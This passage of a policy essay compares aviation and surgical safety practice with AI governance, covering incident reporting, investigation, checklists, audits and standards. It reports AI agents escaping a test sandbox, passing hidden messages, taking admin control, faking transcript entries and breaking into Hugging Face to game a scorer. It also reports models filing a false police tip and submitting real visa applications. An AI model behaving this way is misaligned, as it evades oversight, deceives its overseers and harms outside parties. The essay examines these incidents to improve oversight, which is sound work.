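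Westover would prefer simpler limits for now, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research. An inspector could check a model's age far more easily than an argument about its behaviour. But the ban would delay safe and dangerous models equally, and a dangerous model would still be dangerous after six months unless someone had used the time to find out why.

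## Incident reporting and investigation from aviation, applied to AI

Even an accepted safety case can miss a danger, and engineers may learn of it only through an accident or a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of near misses, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents.

### Confidential reports of near misses

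On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop. All 92 people on board died. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

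The FAA agreed to pay for the Aviation Safety Reporting System and asked NASA to run it, because NASA does not investigate or punish pilots. The system opened in April 1976. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant reports what happened. An analyst removes anything that could identify the reporter and codes the event so that researchers can find similar ones. If the report points to a danger that needs attention, such as a confusing airport procedure, NASA alerts whoever can correct it. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

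People who file reports get limited protection in return. The FAA will usually not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for breaking a rule if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA returns the part of the form with the pilot's name, stamped with the date, so the pilot has proof of the report and NASA keeps no record of who wrote it.

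The system now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. Reports that don't lead to an alert can still reveal patterns. For example, reports contributed to the 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical stages of flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

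### Independent accident investigation

The NTSB is independent of the FAA. It can demand evidence but cannot fine anyone. It invites the airline and the manufacturer to help establish the facts, since they know the aircraft best, but its own staff write the analysis. It then publishes the probable cause and its recommendations. The Department of Transportation does not have to accept the recommendations, but it must reply within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

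The two channels depend on five conditions. Reporters need protection, and a third party they trust has to receive the evidence. Everyone has to describe events in the same terms, or nobody can count them. Operators must preserve the records, and someone must be required to respond to the recommendations.

The last condition is hard to meet even in aviation. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come unsafely close near that airport thousands of times before. The board's chair blamed organisations that had failed to act on available data and "heed repeated recommendations", according to Bloomberg's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal 2025 Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026).

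### Where people report AI incidents

A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, the best-known collection of AI failures. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event. Most entries rely on news stories, so a fatal crash involving a self-driving car will appear, but the electricity supplier's wrong date probably will not. The number of entries therefore depends as much on what interests journalists as on how often AI fails.

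The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a common framework that lists what an incident report should contain but does not require anyone to report. It uses the term "AI hazard" differently from safety engineers, to mean an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which is close to what aviation calls a near miss. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary American reporting hub that would use the OECD's definitions and be modelled partly on NASA's system.

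The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A similar duty covers high-risk systems, but the July 2026 amendments postponed the main rules for those systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From 2027, that office must produce yearly summaries that leave out the companies' names.

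| Condition | US aviation | AI Incident Database | EU and Californian laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for reporters | No penalty for most honest mistakes | None for company insiders | California exempts reports from public-records requests, but neither law gives immunity |
| Trusted third party | NASA, which cannot punish | A nonprofit | In the EU, the office that also enforces the rules; in California, a separate office |
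| Shared vocabulary | Analysts code every report | Editors classify entries | Each law has its own definition |
| Preserved records | Flight recorders, and a duty to keep wreckage | Mostly news articles | EU providers must document serious incidents |
| Duty to answer recommendations | Yes, within 90 days | No | No |

Both laws define most reportable incidents by the harm they cause, so most near misses don't have to be reported. In California, losing control of a model is reportable only if it injures or kills someone. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

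Newer proposals are closer to aviation's approach. In August 2026, an alliance of more than 100 companies and other organisations published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which members would share incidents confidentially (Linux Foundation, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, 2026). Members would have 72 hours to notify customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the draft is modelled on NASA's system, and that a company would have to report an incident even if its agent had treated its environment as a simulation. Unlike NASA, the alliance has members who would be reporting on themselves.

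In October, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident". According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the term covers any event in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if this affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The agencies also ask developers to look for root causes and to keep logs that are hard to tamper with. If companies complied, these logs would meet the condition that operators preserve the records.

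### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents in an environment meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. Some of them found a way out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected and responded to an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about agents inside OpenAI's network led its staff to investigate. On 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, they identified OpenAI's own agents as the likely intruders, informed Hugging Face and stopped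 the tests. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes several earlier near misses. In May, agents began leaving messages for each other in a shared software store, and some reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to similar activity, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the store crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents set up new message boards and escaped through a different flaw.

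Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on these warnings. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. By contrast, before the TWA crash, a warning had at least reached every pilot at one airline.

OpenAI invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

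OpenAI (2026) had announced in July that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete as instructed. They had found a shortcut that would have earned full marks, but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Restricting access to the solutions would therefore do little to stop models that want to study the scorer, but removing impossible tasks would take away one of their reasons to cheat.

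### How independent the investigators were

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI supplied the additional data they asked for, but they could not search the company's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

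OpenAI also set the dates and agreed the seven questions in advance. The questions excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards had worked and whether the proposed remedies were adequate. This is like an airline letting crash investigators examine the flight but not the maintenance records. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions other than what the report notes.

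METR accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits it worried that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings. An accident board has less reason for this worry because airlines cannot refuse its investigators.

Another problem was that the agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, whereas a pilot cannot easily rewrite a flight recorder. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all apparently small experiments. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had also gained control of the system that held them. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents materially altered the messages, but cannot rule it out.

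There was too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. METR found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents in the text. The main counts are probably reliable, because the researchers could trace messages to transcripts, but judgements about the agents' motives deserve more caution.

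A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* praised the researchers but criticised OpenAI's terms and called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". A US Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would come closer to that. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, it would create a five-member board with the power to demand evidence, a duty to publish its findings, and a voluntary system for anonymised near-miss reports. In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a proposal with support from both parties.

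### When nobody outside notices

*Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues that the public might never have heard about OpenAI's earlier failures if its agents had not attacked another company. Other victims may not notice anything. For example, one Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Another model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer notes that Anthropic itself reported this to the government.

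OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency, which runs Medicare health insurance. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* mentions the case and adds that AI companies largely investigate and report such breaches themselves. In such cases, outsiders need to know when the access happened, when the company discovered it and when it told the government. A deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have made little difference in the Philadelphia case, because most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip.

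Independent researchers could help find such cases sooner. METR wants companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and let outsiders investigate the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Near misses among frequent small errors

An agent that breaks into another company is a rare and distinct event, like a near collision. Hallucinations are far more common. If every false statement that a clinician corrects in a draft counted as a near miss, 31 physicians in the Californian trial of AI scribes would have produced about 870 reports in two months, assuming all their drafts had errors at the same rate as the ones they rated. That is a tenth of the number that all of American aviation produces in one month. A hospital could instead ask for a report only when a potentially severe error gets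 past a check, for example when a pharmacist notices a wrong dose in a note that a doctor has already signed.

Reports are also a poor measure of how common an error is. Suppose the electricity supplier sends 10,000 letters a month, and 2% contain a hallucination. If one customer in 20 notices the error, and one in ten of those complains, the supplier receives one complaint about 200 wrong letters. If the error rate doubles, it can expect two, an increase that could easily be chance. But if a clerk checks a random sample of 500 letters, the same doubling raises the expected number of errors from ten to 20, just above the upper limit of a three-sigma control chart.

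Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, suggests adding a button to every AI product for reporting suspected hallucinations to both the company and a shared safety organisation. This would make complaining easier but the totals harder to interpret. If everyone who noticed an error pressed the button, the supplier would receive ten complaints instead of one, even though its letters had not changed. ACSF (2026), a safety foundation for charter aviation, similarly concludes that pilots' voluntary reports can show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed.

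A small sample will usually miss a rare error, such as the one letter in 10,000 that could lead to a household losing power, but a customer who loses power will probably phone the supplier. The supplier therefore needs sampling to find frequent errors and reports to find rare, serious ones. Airlines also combine routine monitoring with reports. Higgins describes how analysts examine recorded data from every flight to find, for example, a runway where approaches are becoming faster or less well aligned. Pilots' reports can then help to explain why.

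Bias is even less suited to individual reports, because it is a difference between groups. A customer who receives a wrong date in Portuguese cannot see that English speakers get the right one. Groups may also differ in how readily they complain. Suppose 2% of English letters and 4% of Portuguese letters are wrong, and a wrong letter leads to a complaint 10% of the time in English but 5% of the time in Portuguese. The supplier will receive two complaints per 1,000 letters in each language, so it has to check samples of both to find the bias.

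### The proposal for health care

In 2023, Bondi-Kelly and colleagues proposed using aviation as a model for AI in health care. According to Ouyang's *Stratospheric safety standards*, they would give clinicians limited immunity for reporting unsafe AI tools and create an independent authority like the NTSB to audit tools that malfunction. They also see pilots' long training as a model for teaching doctors to use AI.

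Clinicians often fear losing their licence if they admit an error. Immunity addresses that fear, but it cannot help with errors they do not notice. A doctor who has forgotten that a patient mentioned losing weight will not report that the AI scribe left it out, and a nurse could not have recognised one misleading oximeter reading without a blood sample to compare it with. A health system based on this proposal would need to pay for regular checks as well as reports. The researchers do not expect quick results, noting that Congress took decades to build the American system, which puts investigation and enforcement in different bodies.

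### Lawsuits, trade secrets and attackers

In a candid report, a company discloses what failed, when it found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another developer. Aviation reduces the risk by removing the names of people who file reports and limiting penalties. American law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although victims can still sue and use other evidence.

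These protections do not transfer easily to AI companies. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies train frontier models, and readers could probably guess which of them had run a test with tens of thousands of agents. NASA's system also protects people who admit honest mistakes, but does not excuse an airline for a crash. The closest equivalent would protect an OpenAI engineer who reported the May messages, but leave the company responsible for the damage at Hugging Face. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a similar proposal, which would require reports of deaths and other grave events and make reports of near misses voluntary.

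Trade secrets limited what METR could publish. OpenAI allowed it to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, and withheld some details of how the main model was trained. The NTSB, which can examine aircraft makers' confidential designs, also generally keeps trade secrets out of its published reports. But the board decides what readers need to know, whereas OpenAI had the final say over its own non-public information. Competition also matters less in aviation. Higgins reports that airlines agreed not to compete on safety.

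Publishing how an attack worked can help other attackers. Software companies usually handle this risk through coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately, allows time to fix it, often 90 days, and then publishes. OpenAI took the first step on 6 July, when it told the maker of the software store about the flaw that agents had used in June.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that such practices will fail for AI if developers merely adapt them, partly because it is unclear who is responsible for a vulnerability. It may be the company that trained the model, the one that adapted it or the one that connected it to other software. Repairs are also harder when the fault lies in a model's weights, as with a recall of training data. But other developers can benefit from a warning before the fault is repaired. They could have learned in May, through a confidential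 exchange, that agents were passing messages through a shared software store, and then checked their own agents.

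## How engineering communities take up a borrowed practice

Every borrowed practice, like a warning shared between companies, prevents harm only if the people who receive it change how they work. A company can adopt a practice on paper without changing much. The surgical checklist, borrowed from aviation, is a useful test because researchers measured patient outcomes.

### Checklists in the operating theatre

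Pilots began to rely on checklists after a prototype Boeing bomber crashed in October 1935 because its crew forgot to unlock the flight controls before takeoff. The crew knew how to release the lock, and a checklist is meant to stop skilled people from missing easy steps like this one.

The World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgery in 2008. The surgical team pauses three times to go through it aloud. Before the anaesthetic, they confirm the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, they introduce themselves by name and role, and the surgeon describes the difficult steps ahead. Before the patient leaves the operating room, a nurse confirms that no sponge or needle is missing.

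Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients treated before it was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The hospitals had plenty of room for improvement, since only two had routinely confirmed the patient's identity and the site of the operation aloud in the theatre, and none had held formal team briefings.

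Other hospitals quickly adopted surgical checklists. From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used one, which allowed *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) to study 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% in a three-month period before the checklist to 0.65% in a similar period afterwards, and the complication rate fell from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

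Despite that result, the checklist may have helped patients in Ontario. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. It excludes the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues found, but not a smaller benefit that would save many lives.

### Why the results differed

Study design may be part of the explanation. Haynes and colleagues had no control group, so they could not separate the checklist's effect from other changes at the same hospitals. Staff also knew that researchers were studying them, and people often work more carefully when watched. The results held whether or not a data collector was in the room, but this does not rule out this effect, because the whole hospital knew about the project.

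Successful hospitals are also more likely to publish. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six of 101 hospitals and rose significantly at three. Chance alone would produce two or three significant changes in each direction. If only the six had written papers, the checklist would have looked very effective.

The patients differed too. About 61% of those in Ontario went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals, so the Ontario patients had less to gain. But Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths among patients who stayed overnight either.

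A randomised trial avoids several of these problems. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, one at a time in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5% of those in which staff used the whole checklist. When the researchers included operations in which staff had skipped some or all of it, the fall was still 7.5 percentage points. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance. The share of orthopaedic operations also rose from a third to more than half, but the benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

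*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, suggests that the wider evidence is mixed. In one American study of 6,935 patients, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths did not fall, and infections did not change significantly after six other kinds of surgery. Across seven kinds of surgery, a checklist with no effect would appear to help or harm at least one about 30% of the time.

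Another explanation is that many Ontario teams did not really use the checklist. The hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but they measured this themselves. The safety researcher Lucian Leape believed the checklist had probably failed because it "was not actually used", according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. He cited a British study in which observers saw teams comply with the checks before surgery 55% of the time and those after surgery 9%.

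For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists. Many said staff marked some checklists as complete when they were not. One surgeon said nurses tended to tick the box because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Some hospitals had announced the checklist in a memo and offered little training. Most of the clinicians invited did not take part, so the interviews are better evidence of how the practice failed than of how often it did.

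Adapting a practice locally can help or harm. Haynes and colleagues let each hospital fit the checklist into its own routine, but they also required a local leader and management support, and visited every site. The Norwegian hospitals also adapted the checklist. Some of the Canadian hospitals changed it so staff no longer had to meet at the crucial moments, which removed the discussion that might have revealed a problem.

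Partial use could account for much of the difference between the studies. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. If full use cuts deaths by 40% and partial use has no effect, the same completion rate in Ontario would have cut deaths by about 16%, a reduction that the Ontario study could not rule out. This calculation assumes that teams were equally likely to complete the checklist for healthy and very sick patients, which is doubtful because they may skip it in an emergency.

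An AI company could easily repeat Ontario's mistake. If the electricity supplier tells its clerk to tick "checked against the current policy page" before sending each letter, and the manager monitors the ticks, the manager will soon see a figure close to 100%, whether or not the clerk checks the letters. The test with planted errors suggested for AI scribes would better measure whether the clerk checks them, provided the supplier removed any planted errors the clerk missed before the letters went out.

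### Can organisations learn to run dangerous technology safely?

A practice may not suit a new technology even if people follow it faithfully. Safety researchers have long disagreed about how much organisations can achieve by working carefully.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but the operators thought it was shut because a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable, though rare, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity allows small faults to combine in ways nobody foresees, and tight coupling means that each step follows so quickly from the last that people have no time to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help,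 because they make the system more complex.

High reliability theory is more optimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants that had few serious accidents despite their dangerous work. They attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting mistakes. Authority could also shift to whoever was closest to the problem; for example, even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck can stop a landing.

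Commercial aviation's safety record supports the optimists. The National Academies committee cites a 2022 risk of 0.11 deaths per million flights for a jet passenger. At that rate, someone who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Perrow's supporters can reply that accidents still happen. A theory that predicts rare accidents is hard to refute with any safety record, so engineers may learn more by asking how complex and tightly coupled a particular system is.

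Making the supplier's refund agent wait 14 days instead of two before cutting off the electricity loosens the coupling, because it gives a customer time to object. Adding a second AI agent to check the first would make the system more complex. Under both theories, the longer wait would therefore be the better choice. But high reliability organisations usually learned from years of similar operations, while a model vendor can replace its product within months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also worked much faster than the people investigating their activity.

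Sceptics object to checklists in particular. They argue that aviation and surgery are well understood, so an expert can list the steps that matter, whereas AI researchers often do not know what could go wrong. A company that adopts expensive rituals may feel safer without being safer. Its staff will start to skip steps that seem pointless, and once they have done so often enough without an accident, skipping will seem normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the Challenger disaster. Hospitals illustrate a related danger, as they may nearly eliminate a few errors that are easy to count and still make many others.

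One reply to the sceptics is that ordinary power stations are well understood but still have many random mishaps. If nuclear plants have fewer, some of their practices are probably more than ritual. Even the sceptics often accept blame-free reporting and training that teaches junior crew members to challenge a captain, neither of which requires a complete list of dangers.

Much AI work is also more routine than the objection implies. A company knows that it should record the version of its data and test a backup before a release, even though nobody knows how to list every way a model could deceive its developers. Similarly, some items on the surgical checklist only make people share what they know, and none explain how to operate. Before OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July 2026, a similar pause could have required someone to tell the incident response leaders about every earlier alert. That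 might have prevented the attack, but only if someone had the authority to delay the test.

### Publication rules and technical standards

Engineers may take up a practice because they believe in it or because an outside body requires or rewards it. Conferences have unusual power over AI researchers, whose careers depend on publishing. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to answer a checklist about matters such as their data, the limits of their results and whether others can repeat the experiments, and it rejects papers that omit the checklist.

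Some evidence suggests that such rules work. In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy encouraging authors to share their code. Joelle Pineau and colleagues reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half to about three quarters in a year. They could not separate the effect of the checklist from that of the policy, and published code can still contain mistakes. The rules also do not apply to companies that release products without submitting papers.

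Technical standards affect more of how a company works. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. A company has to assign responsibility, assess risks, audit itself and correct the faults it finds, and an independent body can then certify it. Certification shows that the company has these processes, but not that its models are accurate. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers ways to measure and manage data quality for machine learning. A developer could use it to decide what to record about missing values or unrepresentative samples, but would still have to choose limits that suit its product.

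The effects of ISO 9001, an older standard for quality management, give some idea of what certification might achieve. David Levine and Michael Toffel matched Californian companies that adopted it with similar companies that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive and grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Despite the matching, the adopters may have been better run to begin with.

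Standards can also preserve the core of a practice while adapting it to a new field. The National Academies committee describes how IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems, became the basis for separate standards for cars and railways. Aviation's draft standard for machine learning is a similar attempt, and its long development shows that the process can be slow.

### Data duties in the EU AI Act

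The European Union's AI Act makes data quality a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Providers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive information such as ethnicity to find and correct bias.

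Suppose a company trains its recruiting software on 50,000 past applications, of which only 300 came from people over 60. The company would have to ask whether 300 is enough for the jobs its customers will advertise, and what to do if it is not. The Act sets no minimum number. Harmonised European standards are meant to supply more detail, and a company that follows one can presume that it meets the part of the law the standard covers.

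The duties were postponed partly because those standards were late. The duties will now apply to systems such as recruiting software from December 2027, and to AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts, from August 2028, so nobody can measure their effect yet. Several large developers had published no training-data summaries months after a separate requirement in the Act took effect, which suggests that a legal duty alone may not be enough.

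### Audits, embedded evaluators and voluntary promises

Ontario relied on hospitals to report on themselves. An outside auditor could check whether an AI company does what it claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to non-public information examine the most capable developers, including their security, internal use of models and safety decisions.

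Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

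Because models change often, Brundage and colleagues want each finding to expire when the conditions it depends on no longer hold. They propose automatic monitoring of things that change quickly and periodic reviews of things that change more slowly, such as safety culture. They warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", as happened with many surgical checklists.

Letting companies pay their own auditors is a serious weakness, because the auditors may want to be hired again. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported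 more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. This is stronger evidence than most research on AI governance offers, but factory emissions are much easier to measure than the goals a model has learned.

Brundage and colleagues propose several similar protections, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and new ways to pay for audits. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American listed companies. Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, which could gain business from it. State lawmakers have also taken up outside audits, in Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, the Californian bill would require AI auditors to register with the state, so it would regulate auditors rather than developers.

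Embedded evaluators work inside a company for longer than a typical audit lasts. Six people from Apollo Research are currently doing this at OpenAI, as described in the section on safety cases. Embedded evaluators may notice things a visitor would miss, such as an engineer's unanswered warning, but they may also come to see problems as their hosts do. It is too early to tell whether the arrangement changes what a developer builds.

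In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. It could still have some effect, because a signatory that refused an audit would have to explain why. However, a vague promise is easy to keep, and the companies could end up reporting excellent figures that they produced themselves, as the Ontario hospitals did.

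### Insurance, procurement and professional licences

An insurer risks its own money, so it has a reason to check whether a safeguard works. It could offer the supplier a lower premium if ordinary software limits the refunds the agent can issue. American insurers supported a similar approach in the 1890s, when they helped establish Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment that might cause fires.

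AI is harder to insure because there are few past losses to base premiums on, and one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. The researchers want governments to decide these requests quickly and to require developers that sell to the state to have explicit cover.

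They also want public buyers to require audits, with the strictest rules for fields such as health and defence. A hospital could refuse to buy an AI scribe until the vendor had passed a test with planted errors. This needs no new law, but the hospital must have someone who can tell a good test from a bad one.

Training and licensing apply to individual engineers rather than companies. A civil engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose the right to practise, which gives the engineer a reason to refuse if a manager pushes for approval. AI engineers generally need no licence. The United States introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013, but fewer than 100 people took it in its first five sittings, and the examiners dropped it in 2019. Few people had a reason to earn the licence because most software jobs did not require it.

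Training can help even without a licence. Urbach and colleagues observe that, apart from the original eight-hospital study, large benefits from surgical checklists appeared only where hospitals added extensive team training or used a much longer set of checks. Leape thought regulation works best once a valuable practice has become the norm. This would favour training engineers and testing a practice before making it compulsory. However, companies may never adopt an expensive practice while their competitors can avoid it.

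| Channel | Who usually pays | Who can refuse | What happens to a firm that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference rules | Authors, mostly in time | Firms that do not need to publish there | The conference rejects its paper |
| ISO standards | The firm seeking a certificate | Any firm | It may lose customers who want the certificate |
| EU data duties | The provider | No provider of a high-risk system in the EU | Fines, or an order to withdraw the product |
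| Voluntary audit | Usually the audited firm | Any firm | Outsiders may distrust its claims |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the agreement | Any firm | Criticism, but no legal penalty |
| White House accord | The signatories | Any firm | Criticism, but no legal penalty |
| Insurance | The policyholder | Firms that can bear their own losses | Higher premiums or no cover |
| Public procurement | The bidder, who may raise the price | Firms that do not need public contracts | It loses the contract |
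| Compulsory licence | The engineer or employer | Nobody who wants to do the work legally | Its engineers cannot approve the work |

Insurance and procurement requirements would influence the largest AI developers less than their smaller competitors, because a company with billions in revenue can cover many of its own losses and do without a particular public contract. Only laws and compulsory licences leave developers no way to refuse, and neither yet governs how they handle data for high-risk systems.

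### What the two communities can learn from each other

The people who would carry out these rules have different habits. The National Academies committee's report on using machine learning in safety-critical systems describes the V-model, in which engineers analyse the requirements first and then plan the design and tests around them, to try to find mistakes at the start, when they are cheapest to correct. Machine learning developers more often begin with data and a benchmark, and discover much of what a model does only after training it.

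Model developers could borrow the practice of deciding in advance which harms matter and how much risk is tolerable. The committee says this requires discussion among engineers, companies, regulators and the public, and that the answers change as a technology matures. The Wright brothers accepted more danger than an airline passenger would today, but the danger was mostly to themselves. An AI developer may be experimenting on customers who have not agreed to it.

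Safety engineers could learn from how quickly software developers test and correct a product in use. The committee describes a newer cycle in which development continues alongside operation. This suits a model that changes every few months better than a single approval does. Some of the safety engineers' own standards also suit AI, such as ISO 21448 for cars, which covers dangers that arise when a system works as intended but meets a situation it can't handle, as with the supplier's outdated letter.

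Neither development model fully accounts for the role of people, according to the committee. Both communities therefore need specialists who study how people use machines, including how long a clerk can check fluent drafts before losing concentration.

### The cost to small developers

Many of these practices cost about the same whatever the size of the company. A £50,000 audit would take 10% of annual revenue at a company with revenue of £500,000, but 0.001% at one with £5 billion. If the findings expire whenever the model changes, a small company that releases four updates a year may have to pay for several audits or release fewer improvements. Large companies might even welcome rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

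Rules can vary with size and risk. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the most capable ones, which leaves out most small companies. The AI Act caps many fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, using the lower figure for small companies and the higher for all others. A small company with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €60,000. The lower cap doesn't reduce the cost of compliance, though. The maker of the pneumonia tool would still need its 300 confirmed cases from the minority group, whatever the company's size.

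Small developers could share some of that cost. A group of hospitals could collect and label the X-rays once, then test every company's tool on them for a modest fee. The hospitals would have to keep the images secret and replace some of them regularly.
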